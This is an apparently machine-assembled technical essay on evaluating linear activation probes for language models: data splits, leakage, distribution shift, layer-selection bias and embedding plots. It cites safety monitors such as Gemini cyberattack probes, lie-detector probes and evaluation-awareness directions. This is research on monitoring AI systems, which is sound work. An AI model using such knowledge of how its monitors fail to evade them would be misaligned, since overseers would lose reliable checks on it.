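# Comparing embedding distributions to judge whether activation probes generalise to held-out questions

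## What a probe is and why held-out questions are a problem

A white-box probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes a language model's internal activations as input instead of the model's text output. Researchers train probes to predict whether the model will answer a question correctly, whether a statement is true, or whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's use of probes for this last purpose in user-facing versions of its Gemini models. In each case, developers train the probe on questions with known labels and then rely on it for questions without labels. A probe can do well on questions like those in its training data and badly on others, and its output looks much the same in both cases.

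### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), an early paper on the subject, used OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-2-7B. Both models have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, so a question of 20 tokens yields 640 activations. An activation is one kind of embedding, which is a vector that represents a text. The output of a separate text-embedding model is another kind.

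Most probes use a small part of all this, so the designer has to pick a layer and a token. The choice of token matters because an activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, took the last token of the question, so the probe has to predict success before the model has written anything. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how knowledge passes from training data into a model's behaviour, appends a candidate answer to the question and takes the last token of the pair. The simplest of the Gemini probes scores every token of the input and averages the scores. Moreno Cencerrado's group also compared layers and found that early ones did poorly and that performance levelled off about halfway through the model.

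### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe turns an activation h into a single number:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a vector of weights with the same number of entries as h, and b is a constant called the bias. The dot product w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. If h had three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), with w = (0.5, 1, 2) and b = −0.2, the score would be 1 − 1 + 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice answering, passes this score through the logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.8 becomes 0.69.

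The weight vector w is the probe direction. The score depends only on the position of h along that direction, so two activations that differ only perpendicular to w get the same score, however far apart they are.

Logistic regression, one of two common ways to find w, chooses w and b to make the sigmoid outputs match the labels. The penalty for an output p is −log p if the example is positive and −log(1 − p) if it is negative. An optimiser looks for the w and b with the smallest total penalty. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) also penalises the squared length of w, a standard way to reduce the risk of fitting noise.

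The other method needs no optimiser. Average the activations of the questions that the model answered correctly, average those of the questions it got wrong, and subtract: w = μ_true − μ_false. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues then measure each activation from the midpoint μ of the two averages, so that

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Multiplied out, this is the same linear form as before, with weights w/‖w‖ and bias −μ·w/‖w‖. Fitting it to 10,000 stored activations took them under three minutes without a graphics processor. About 160 labelled questions gave robust results, and 2,560 did as well as all 48,540.

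Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions w. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, imagine a model that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not orthogonal to it. Logistic regression tilts w away from the truth direction to cancel interference from the other feature. The difference of means still points along the truth direction, provided the feature varies independently of truth. The tilt helps on data like the training data, and there Marks and Tegmark apply a similar correction to the difference of means, multiplying it by the inverse of the covariance matrix. They omit this correction when they test on other datasets. The two methods classified about equally well on the two larger LLaMA-2 models, but the difference of means did worse on the smallest. So two probes of similar accuracy may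 point in different directions.

### AUROC, and why accuracy can fall without it

Most of the literature grades probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Take five questions that a model has answered, with invented probe scores:

| Question | Model's answer | Score | Score, all lowered by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
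| A | correct | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| B | correct | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| C | incorrect | 0.6 | −1.9 |
| D | correct | 0.4 | −2.1 |
| E | incorrect | −1.0 | −3.5 |

Pairing each of the three correct answers with each of the two incorrect ones gives six pairs. The correct answer scores higher in five of them (all but D against C), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Classifying answers with the probe also requires a threshold. With a threshold of 0, the probe misclassifies only C, so its accuracy is 80%.

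If every score drops by 2.5, as happens when all the new activations lie further back along w, their order is unchanged, so AUROC stays at 0.83. But all five scores are now below the threshold, so the probe labels every answer incorrect and accuracy is 40%.

A real probe's threshold can also fit new sentences badly. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on sentences built mostly from fixed patterns, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", and tested it on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself. At the best layer, its AUROC was 0.76, but its accuracy was only 0.64 with the threshold at 0.5. It labelled roughly 70% of the sentences true, while human judges had labelled 48.6% true. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold, 0.88, and accuracy on the rest was 0.71. Their classifier was a small neural network, but a linear probe's threshold can be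 wrong for new data in the same way.

In a larger test, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) fitted difference-of-means probes to detect breaches of written rules in 20 regulatory domains and tested each probe on every other domain. Average AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.952 in the training domain to 0.943 in the others. With the threshold carried over from the training domain, average accuracy fell from 0.903 to 0.880, but in the worst cases it fell to 0.556, close to chance. A threshold that gave 5% false alarms in the training domain gave 7% in the median domain and 26–31% at the 95th percentile.

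The AUROC half of that result needs some caution because all 20 domains come from one benchmark with one template, and a model that only counts words reached 0.896 on it. Ranking also gets worse when the held-out questions differ more from the training questions. When Sadhu and colleagues pooled eleven quite different datasets and held out one at a time, average AUROC was 0.728, compared with 0.849 for probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

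### Source and target

Careful researchers divide their labelled questions into four splits. They fit w and b on the training split and compare probe designs, such as different layers, on the search split. They check the chosen design and set its threshold on the validation split, then use the test split once to measure the result.

If all four come at random from one pool, though, the test measures performance only on further questions from that pool. The source is the distribution the training questions come from, the target is the distribution someone applies the probe to, and transfer is how well a probe trained on the source performs on the target. "Held-out" questions can be unseen questions from the source or questions from a new target, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

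The experiment of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues makes the gap concrete. They trained difference-of-means probes on TriviaQA, a large set of general trivia, and used them to predict correct answers on five other sets. These are the AUROCs for two of their six models:

| Test questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (source) | 0.804 | 0.826 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.722 | 0.708 |
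| Which country a city is in | 0.732 | 0.880 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.680 | 0.770 |
| Simple sums ("What is 5 plus 2?") | 0.858 | 0.835 |
| GSM8K (school maths word problems) | 0.534 | 0.499 |

On GSM8K, both probes performed at chance. Training on more trivia did not help, as the result stayed near chance at every training set size. The signal was present, since probes trained on each dataset separately did decently on held-out questions from that dataset. In the line above, both probes ranked sums slightly better than they ranked fresh trivia, even though sums have about as little to do with trivia as word problems do. Judging by how unfamiliar the questions looked would therefore have led to rejecting a working probe.

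Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes of various designs on data at increasing distances from the target. They scored the probes on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is as good as perfect knowledge of the answers' quality. One of the more robust designs, applied to a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.63 on short answers when source and target matched, 0.46 after training on a range of other datasets, and 0.32 after training on a single dataset from a different task. The probability that the model had assigned to its own answer, a baseline that needs no training, scored 0.57 in all three cases. So a modest shift between source and target was enough to make this probe worse than the baseline. The drop was smaller when a language model graded the answers, from 0.68 to 0.45 instead of from 0.63 to 0.32.

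The obvious fix is to add target data to the training set, if the data and budget are available. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, and that training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much.

### Three kinds of shift

Here h is the activation and y is the label, with y = 1 if the model answers correctly. The usual definitions distinguish types of distribution shift by which part of the joint distribution of h and y stays fixed. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) gives them compactly.

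Under covariate shift, the distribution of h changes, but P(y|h), the chance of each label given the activation, does not. For example, the training questions might be mostly about films, with a few on geography, while users ask mostly about geography. The mix of questions has changed, but the model is as likely as before to get any particular question right.

Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change, but P(h|y), the distribution of activations within each label, does not. Suppose a model answers 80% of logged questions correctly, and a researcher builds a balanced training set by drawing at random 500 questions it answered correctly and 500 it answered incorrectly. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an answer is correct given its activation then differs between the training set and the log. If an activation is equally common in both groups, the odds that the answer is correct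 are even in the balanced set and four to one in the log.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between activations and labels that a new mix of labels cannot account for. For example, the same frozen model might be asked "Who holds the men's marathon world record?" in two different years. Its activations on the question are identical both times, and so is its answer if random sampling is switched off. If another runner has taken the record in between, an answer that was labelled correct the first time is labelled incorrect the second.

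Marks and Tegmark plotted LLaMA-2-13B's activations for statements of the form "The city of X is in Y" and for the same statements with "not" inserted. In early layers, the plain statements separated into true and false along one direction, and the negated statements separated along the opposite direction. In later layers, the two directions aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggest the cause is a feature such as close association. Paris is closely associated with France, so the feature would indicate truth in the plain statement and falsehood in the negated one. A probe that used this feature to classify the plain statements correctly would consistently misclassify the negated ones.

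This is arguably a covariate shift with too simple a probe, since the word "not" also changes the activations, and a curved boundary might fit both sets of statements if they lie in separate regions. The damage to a linear probe is the same whichever name we use. Because "not" changes the activations, someone could notice this shift without labels, which isn't possible when a marathon record is broken and the activations stay the same.

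Better statistics will not remove that limit, because unlabelled data cannot reveal a change in P(y|h) if P(h) stays the same, as *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* points out. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) makes the same point with an example in which the inputs follow the same normal distribution before and after their relation to the labels changes. In the experiments of Stacey and colleagues, where linear probes trained separately on each distribution still worked, the relation between activations and correctness does seem to have changed between datasets. Whether the distribution of activations also changed detectably is a separate question.

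### Checking before the labels arrive

An unlabelled check is worth trying because labels can take a lot of compute or human effort to produce. Labelling a question for a correctness probe requires an answer and a judgement of whether that answer is correct. Lugoloobi and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question to estimate how often their smaller models succeeded, but only five for the larger GPT-OSS-20B, to save compute. A program can check a maths answer against a key, but people usually have to judge open-ended text. Azaria and Mitchell had three judges search the web to check the 245 sentences in their test, and some of the verdicts are still debatable. For example, all three judged "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" to be false, although it is true in winter.

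Activations can be collected without grading any answers. The model computes them whenever it processes a question, so the only extra computation in deployment is running the probe. Collecting them specially takes more. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used about 160 hours of GPU time for their six models, most of it on this step. Still, a team with ten thousand questions from a new source could have all their activations long before it had marked the answers, and could compare them with the activations of the training questions. This comparison could miss a harmful change or pick up harmless ones. If a marathon record had been broken, the correct answer would change but the question's activations would not. Simple sums would presumably produce many differences in activations, none of them harmful to the probe.

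## Building the four splits and choosing a probe with them

The result of comparing activations on training and held-out questions depends largely on how the researcher built the splits. If the researcher randomly divides ten thousand questions into four splits, they will look alike in any plot, whereas training on trivia and testing on maths problems builds in a difference that the plot will show.

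### What each split decides

The training split should determine the probe's weights and bias, and also every number used to compute the probe's input. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of what activations reveal about later events in a story, subtracts the training mean from each entry of the activation, divides by the training standard deviation, and applies the same numbers to the validation and test data. Recomputing the means on the test questions would feed information about those questions into the probe. It would also cancel any uniform shift in the activations, which is one of the failures a test on new questions should expose.

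The researcher uses the search split to choose which layer and token to read, how strongly to penalise long weight vectors (the regularisation), and which architecture to use, such as a linear probe or a small neural network. They fit every candidate on the training questions, score each one on the search questions and keep the best. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* tried five regularisation strengths from 0.01 to 100 for each probe, then chose the layer with the best average score. Ties went to the stronger penalty and the earlier layer. A tie-break rule hardly affects the score, but it leaves one less decision that someone could make after seeing the results.

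Some researchers then refit the winning design on more data. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026), a study of detecting false answers and faulty reasoning steps, chose a layer by fitting on 70% of the questions from each source and scoring on the other 30%, then refitted on all the questions. Refitting gives the probe more examples but slightly changes its weights, so its threshold should come from questions that neither fit has used.

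The validation split is needed because the winning probe's search score is usually too high. Scoring that probe on fresh questions gives a fairer estimate, and the same questions can also be used to set the threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error on their validation data, counting the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks.

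The test split is used once, to measure the result. If a researcher gets a disappointing score and goes back to try another layer, the test questions have influenced the choice of probe, and the next score is in effect a search score. *PRISM* (2026), a study of steering models that call software tools, froze the layer before the final test and used no test outcomes to choose it.

The search split goes by different names. *PRISM* calls the data it used to choose the layer "Validation I", while other researchers call this split a development set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) has no separate search split. It chooses its layer by five-fold cross-validation, which cuts the training data into five parts, fits on four, scores on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been scored once. Many papers also merge search and validation, so that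 one set of questions picks the design and sets the threshold. The harm from merging depends on how many designs the researcher tried and how many questions there were.

### Four ways to divide the questions

Each activation is one row in the probe's dataset, and a question can contribute several rows, for example one for each answer option. The researcher therefore first decides whether to split the data by row or by question. They can then hold out whole topics or datasets, or train on easy questions and test on hard ones.

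| Way of splitting | What differs between the splits | What a good test score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by row | Only chance, and rows from one question land on both sides | Whether the probe works on any new question |
| At random, by question | Only chance | Whether it works on other topics, formats or difficulties |
| By topic or dataset | Topic, and usually the share of correct answers | Whether it works when something the topics have in common changes |
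| From easy to hard | Difficulty, and with it the share of correct answers | Whether it works on equally hard questions of another kind |

Neither random split creates a shift, so neither can show how a shift affects the probe. Splitting by topic creates covariate shift, since the held-out questions have different activations, and some label shift, because models know more about some topics than others. It can also create concept shift, as when Marks and Tegmark moved from plain statements to negated ones. A topic split can't show the effect of changing something that stays constant across topics. Sadhu and colleagues used one template for all 20 regulatory domains, so holding out a domain never tested the probe on a new template.

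If "easy" means that the model usually succeeds, an easy-to-hard split necessarily changes the label proportions. Suppose the model gets 90% of the easy questions right and 30% of the hard ones. The odds of a correct answer drop from 9:1 to 3:7, a factor of 21. If nothing else changed, a probe that gave an answer a 95% chance of being correct after training on easy questions should give it about 48% among the hard ones. The probe would still rank answers in the same order, but its threshold would have to change. In practice something else probably changes too, because a slip on an easy question and a guess on a hard one are different kinds of mistake and may produce different activations.

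### Leakage

Leakage is overlap between splits, and it usually makes held-out questions easier than new ones. It had the opposite effect in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026), which trained a probe to detect when a prompt contradicts what the model remembers. Each example in the training data, NQ-Swap, has two versions, one with the right answer in the passage and one with a wrong answer of the same type in its place. When Yen split the rows at random, the two versions often ended up in different splits, and held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Keeping both versions in the same split raised it to 0.56.

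A linear probe can fit any labels if the activations have more entries than there are examples, and Yen had 852 examples with 3,584 entries each. At an early layer with little real signal, the probe more or less memorises its training rows. It then gives a held-out row the same label as its near-identical twin in training, which is wrong because the twins have opposite labels. In the extreme case, a probe copies the label of the nearest training row. With 80% of rows in training, four in five held-out rows have their twin there and get the wrong label, and the rest are right half the time, so accuracy is 10%. If the twins had the same label, as two paraphrases of one question might, the same useless probe would score 90%. An accuracy of 0.244 is low enough to make people look for a bug, but 0.9 could easily pass for a good result.

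This can happen without near-copies. Suppose a balanced set of statements includes ten that mention India, five true and five false, and eight of the ten go into training at random. In 5 of every 9 such splits, training gets four true and four false, and the word "India" is no help. In the other 4, training gets five of one kind and three of the other, so a probe that has learned to associate "India" with the majority kind is wrong on both held-out statements. Averaged over all the splits, its accuracy on the held-out India statements is about 28%. With 100 statements per country the figure is about 42%, so the problem shrinks as the dataset grows. The two parts of an 80/20 split come from the same source, but they are not independent, because an excess of one kind of statement in one part leaves a shortage in the other. Drawing both parts with replacement removes the dependence, although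 some statements then appear in both. Holding out whole countries avoids both problems but makes the test harder.

Multiple-choice data also needs to be split by question. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, collected one activation for each answer option and kept all the options of a question on the same side of the split. If they had split by row, a correct option could have ended up in the validation data while the question's three incorrect options were in the training data with the opposite label. They also rejected a training set of 90,000 questions that accompanies MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark, because it contains many questions from other benchmarks and would have contaminated their transfer tests.

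Two differently worded questions can also depend on the same fact, and a filter for repeated text would miss them. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether models know facts that they fail to state, using questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They removed duplicates and any question that contained its own answer, then dropped training questions that also appeared in the test set. For marriages, they also made sure that no one named in a question in one set was the answer to a question in the other, because "Who is X married to?" gives away the answer to "Who is Y married to?" if X and Y are a couple.

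Grouping also affects the effective sample size. *PRISM* chose its layer using 2,560 responses per model, but these came from only 16 scenarios in 11 families. It estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means recomputing the score on random resamples of the data. In one case, 3,491 of the 10,000 resamples contained only one class. Drawing 11 families with replacement misses any given family 35% of the time, so we would expect about this many if a single family supplied all the examples of one class. If so, the layer was chosen largely on how well each probe handled that family.

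An embedding comparison is unlikely to catch leakage between the training and held-out sets. Near-copies in both sets make the two distributions more alike, so a leaky split looks better than a clean one. A more direct check is to find the nearest training question to each held-out question and read the closest pairs.

### Why the best search score is too high

Suppose a researcher compares 32 probes, one for each layer of a model, that would each classify 75% of new questions correctly. On a search split of 200 questions, each probe's measured accuracy will vary around 0.75 with a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.031. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer will score about 0.75 + 2.07 × 0.031 = 0.81. If the researcher reports that score, it will overstate the probe's accuracy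 by about six percentage points.

| Probes compared | Best score, 200 search questions | Best score, 2,000 search questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 320 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2,500 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The inflation falls a lot with more questions and rises slowly with more probes. It would be smaller for real probes than in the table, because neighbouring layers tend to get the same questions wrong. If the errors of any two probes have correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so with ρ = 0.8 the best of 32 layers would score 0.78 instead of 0.81. Scoring the chosen probe on fresh validation questions brings its expected score back to 0.75 in every case.

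Noise can also lead to choosing the wrong probe. If one design has a true accuracy of 0.78 and another 0.75, and their errors are independent, the worse one will score higher on 200 questions about one time in four. Validation will then give an unbiased score for the worse probe, but the better one will already have been discarded.

Measured effects are of a similar size. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) studies models of brain recordings rather than language models, but its probes work in much the same way. Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average over 36 comparisons, and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine of the 36, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the model's output when the layer was chosen on test data, but lost to it when the layer was chosen on validation data. *Architecture Determines Observability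 of Transformers* (2026), which studies language models, selected layers in two stages and then scored them again on a test split. Nine of twelve models did worse on the test split than on validation, and the average absolute gap was 4.3%. The gap was small partly because each model's best three layers scored nearly the same, so choosing among them made little difference.

### Choosing a probe for questions unlike the training questions

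With enough search questions the inflation disappears, but the search split can still favour the wrong probe if it resembles the training questions more than the target. Suppose probe A has an AUROC of 0.90 on questions like the training questions and 0.60 on the target, while probe B has 0.85 and 0.80. Such a split will favour A, and a larger one will favour A more reliably.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared ten probes for lying on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, and chose the layers with a general validation procedure. For two probes from earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the procedure picked layers 4 and 5, where the probes scored close to guessing on most evaluations. The paper switched to layers 22 and 36, chosen using role-play data, and kept the early layers as controls. The later layers did not clearly solve the problem, since the probe at layer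 36 scored 0.956 on one evaluation and 0.000 on another.

Yen's experiment supports the same conclusion, but less certainly. Layer 20 did best on held-out NQ-Swap examples, at 0.88 against 0.82 for layer 28. The target set was claims that the model had extracted from biographies containing a wrong year, and the probe had to separate claims where the model restored the true year from those where it copied the false one. On these claims, layer 20 had an AUROC of 0.63 and layer 28 had 0.98. But the set had only 108 claims of one kind and 62 of the other, and the middle 95% of random directions at layer 28 had AUROCs from 0.09 to 0.91. The layer 28 probe convincingly beat the random directions for two of Yen's three ways of drawing them.

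The same pattern holds for the probe's inputs. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), a study of probes for model uncertainty, reports that raw features worked well on data like the training data, while structured features held up better on other data. Stacey and colleagues likewise found that design choices that had little effect on matched data had a large effect under shift. These differences don't show up on a search split drawn from the source, so probe selection has to use something else as well.

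The fullest discussion comes from domain generalisation, the study of how to train classifiers on several domains so that they work on an unseen one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that selecting a model is a learning problem, which needs an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. It describes three ways to select a model.

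**Source-like selection** holds back part of each training domain, pools the held-back parts, and chooses the design that does best on the pool. This assumes that the test questions follow roughly the same distribution as the training questions, which is in doubt here. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* uses this kind of selection to choose a layer. It averages over five question-answering datasets and uses no labels from the sixth, but it scores each direction on the dataset the direction came from. The average therefore favours layers that work within datasets rather than layers whose directions transfer to other datasets.

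**A held-out source domain.** This method trains each candidate on all the source domains but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every domain. The design with the best average is then retrained on all the domains. The method assumes that the target is another draw from the same family of domains, so that moving from trivia and geography to sport is about as hard as moving to whatever users will ask. With k source domains, it takes k fits per candidate. *OoD-Bench* (2021), which studied image classifiers, avoided it partly because of the extra fits and partly because holding out one of two domains would remove half the training data. The extra fits matter little for linear probes, which take minutes to fit, but the loss of data is still a problem for anyone with only two datasets.

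If labelled questions from the target are available, a researcher can choose the design that does best on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept this as a fair benchmark of methods for unseen domains. When they report it, they allow only 20 queries per method, one for each setting they tried, because without some limit a researcher could train on the target.

The choice of data used to select settings can change the conclusion. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) cites an observation that, on a dataset of coloured digits, most of the gains from specialised methods vanished once settings were no longer selected on the test domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) measures leakage by the gap between target-based and source-like selection, and recommends using several test domains at once, since a lucky setting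 is less likely to suit them all.

Unlike a team comparing methods, a team about to deploy a probe has good reason to select it on target questions if it can label 200 of them, as long as the final test uses other target questions. Gekhman and colleagues did something close to this. They set aside 10% of their test pool, just under 200 questions per model, as a development set, fitted one probe per layer and kept the layer that did best on that set. They trained the probes only on questions that the model had answered correctly, each paired with an incorrect answer sampled from the same model, because they wanted the probe to tell right answers from wrong ones and not to detect whether the model knew the subject. The training questions were therefore easier for the models than the test questions, on which their default answers were right only about a fifth of the time.

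When target labels are unavailable, a fourth option is to select on data that match neither the source nor the target. OoD-Bench does this, as does the clinical study, which set the level of misleading correlation in its validation data midway between the levels in its training and test data. This approach assumes that a design that works under one shift will work under another.

### The automated search behind the Gemini probes

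Kramár and colleagues made a similar choice with their cyberattack probes. They took ordinary traffic for training from one Google product, and ordinary traffic for validation and testing from another. From the second product, they used non-coding requests for validation and coding requests for testing, so that the threshold would not be tuned to the distribution used to measure the result.

Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points, or seeds, and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss. This lowered the test loss by an average of 0.008 compared with a middling seed, but the median gain was only 0.003, and for one design the chosen seed was slightly worse. The seed that did best on the test data was often much better than the chosen one. For one design, the middling seed had a test loss of 0.076, the chosen seed 0.045 and the best seed 0.022. Kramár and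 colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might close some of the gap. Part of the gap must come from selection, however, because the best of 100 test scores looks better than it should, as does the best of 32 layers.

They also automated the search for architectures with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score well. The search started from an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, and tried about 2,500 architectures. They trained each candidate on 70% of the short attack prompts and 70% of the short harmless ones, and used the remaining 30% to set its threshold. Its score was the largest of several weighted error rates, with a weight of 200 on false alarms in ordinary traffic and 4 on missed attacks.

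Some of the data behind that score were long prompts, which the main experiments reserve for the final evaluation. The paper is inconsistent about which long prompts the score included. The main text excludes long harmless prompts, but the appendix gives false alarms on them a weight of 40. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and doubt that it did much harm, because the architecture also performed well on another model with other datasets. But those datasets involve no jump in prompt length, and the plain attention probe did just as well on them. The results are good evidence that the architecture is sound, but they don't show much about how much the search gained from seeing long prompts.

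Some of the search's apparent progress was also noise. Kramár and colleagues attributed a large early drop in error to lucky seeds, and scored each candidate on several seeds to reduce the effect. During the search, the best architecture seemed to close about half of the gap between the attention probe and a perfect one. In the final comparison, which used different weights and more varied training data, test error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%, a drop of a little over a quarter.

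### Which splits to compare

No published study seems to compare the embeddings of all four splits and check the differences against a probe's results. Stacey and colleagues plotted activations for one set of test questions under three training settings, which compares training sets. The advice that follows is therefore based on reasoning rather than research findings.

Four splits make six pairs, and the three that include the test split matter most. If the training and test activations differ, the probe's weights may not generalise to the test questions. If the search and test activations differ, the search may have picked the wrong layer or architecture, even when the weights are fine. If the validation and test activations differ, the threshold may be wrong for the test questions. In Gekhman and colleagues' design, we would expect the training activations to differ from the others, and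 the development and test activations to match. That would be a reason to trust the choice of layer more than the weights.

If the splits came from a random shuffle, all three comparisons should show no clear difference, so they are a simple test for bugs. Yen found code that added the start-of-text marker twice, and a probe on Mistral-7B had an AUROC of 0.534, barely above guessing. Fixing the bug changed both the AUROC and the layer that the selection rule chose. If the extra marker had been in only some of the splits, the comparisons would have revealed it, because the activations would have differed although the questions did not.

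## Choosing an embedding and plotting the splits

To compare two splits, a researcher first has to choose which vectors to use. A plot then reduces the thousands of numbers in each vector to two. Either step can create a difference between the splits that doesn't affect the probe, or hide one that does.

### Which vectors to compare

The natural embedding to use is the vector that the probe reads, which is the probed model's activation at the probe's layer and token. The probe's scores depend only on this vector, so if its distribution is the same in two splits, the scores also have the same distribution, and any threshold will flag about the same share of questions in both. The probe's accuracy can still differ between the splits because it also depends on the labels.

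Embeddings from a separate text-embedding model instead show whether the texts differ in topic and wording. This comparison doesn't require the probed model's activations, and it works well for finding near-copies. But it uses only the text, so it would miss the doubled start-of-text marker that Yen found.

A text-embedding model also produces the same embeddings whichever model the probe reads. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fitted detectors to activations on easy questions and used them to spot unusual behaviour on hard ones. For questions about city populations, average AUROC was 0.909 with Mistral 7B and 0.494 with Llama 3.1 8B. Both models were given the same questions, so no embedding of the text could have predicted the difference.

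Different layers can give different pictures too, so the researcher should fix the layer before looking at any plot. Someone who looks through 32 layers will probably find one where the splits seem to match. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), a study of how to interpret facts decoded from activations, chose the layer for its single-layer analyses on the training data. When it held out whole continents or historical periods, it fixed the layer in advance at 60% of the model's depth, because the training data contained items from every continent and period, including the held-out ones.

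The choice of token needs the same care. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies how models represent different languages, takes embeddings from the final token of the prompt. The chat template for one of its models, GLM, adds an opening marker for the model's reasoning, so the final token comes after that marker. If a researcher applied such a template to the test questions but not to the training questions, a plot would probably show two separate clouds, whatever the questions were about.

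Numerical precision and batch size, the number of prompts the model processes at once, can affect activations, so using the same settings for all four splits avoids differences from this source. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested probes under changes in both settings. At 32-bit precision, Llama and Qwen produced exactly the same activations at every batch size, but this may not hold for other models or lower precision. *World Properties without World Models* compared its 16-bit activations with a separately computed reference for 60 names per model and dataset, and found cosine similarities above 0.999. This check catches large errors, but two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.999 can still differ by about 4.5% of their length.

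### Pooling, length and scale

Some probes read many tokens, and the comparison should combine the tokens as the probe does. If a linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, as the simplest Gemini probe does, the average score is the score of the average activation:

(1/T) Σ (w·hᵢ + b) = w·h̄ + b

If a probe averages activations over tokens, the right vector to compare is that mean, h̄. For an attention probe, it is the average weighted by the probe's own attention weights. If the probe reads only the last token, an average over all tokens may show differences in activations the probe never uses.

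Averages are also sensitive to length. If every prompt has a fixed template of 20 tokens, the template makes up half of the average for a 20-token question and a tenth for a 180-token question. If the training questions are short and the test questions long, the two sets will lie at different points between the template's mean and the questions' mean, even if their content is similar. The effect is larger if one token has a much bigger activation than the rest, as the first token does in many models.

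Other differences in format can also dominate a plot. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained 345 probes to predict a writer's language proficiency from a model's activations on their essay. Each corpus had its own language, essay prompts and mix of proficiency levels, so a plot coloured by corpus would very likely show clusters but not which of these differences caused them. Colouring the same plot by length or language would help identify the cause. A stricter check is to match the splits on length and template and see whether the gap between them remains.

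The researcher should scale all the splits with the training mean and standard deviation, as for the probe's input. Otherwise, a few entries can dominate the plot. If one of 4,096 uncorrelated entries has a standard deviation of 50 and the others have 1, that entry accounts for 2,500 of a total variance of 6,595, or 38%, and the first axis would show little else.

Some people also divide each vector by its own length, which removes differences in length. If the test activations point the same way as the training activations but are 20% longer, the normalised vectors match while w·h changes by 20%. This step is only appropriate if the probe also takes normalised vectors as input.

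### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The calculation subtracts the mean μ from each activation, computes the covariance matrix, and sorts its eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … by their eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, which are the variances along those directions. A question with activation h appears on the plot at

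(v₁·(h − μ), v₂·(h − μ))

A PCA plot is a projection, so two points are never further apart on it than in the full space, and any gap it shows is also present in the activations. Groups that overlap on the plot may still be separated in the directions it drops. The plot keeps a share (λ₁ + λ₂)/Σλ of the variance, which is often small for text. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) embedded 485,900 paragraphs of Simple English Wikipedia as vectors of 768 numbers for their review of plotting methods, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*. The first two components held 6.6% of the variance, compared with 49.1% for a set of mouse brain cells.

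Two groups of activations can look alike along most directions and still be easy to tell apart. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared activations on prompts from MASK, a test of model honesty, with activations on ordinary user conversations. Directions trained to separate test prompts from real use had AUROCs of 0.7 or more, but the AUROCs of random directions stayed close to 0.5 at every layer of all six models.

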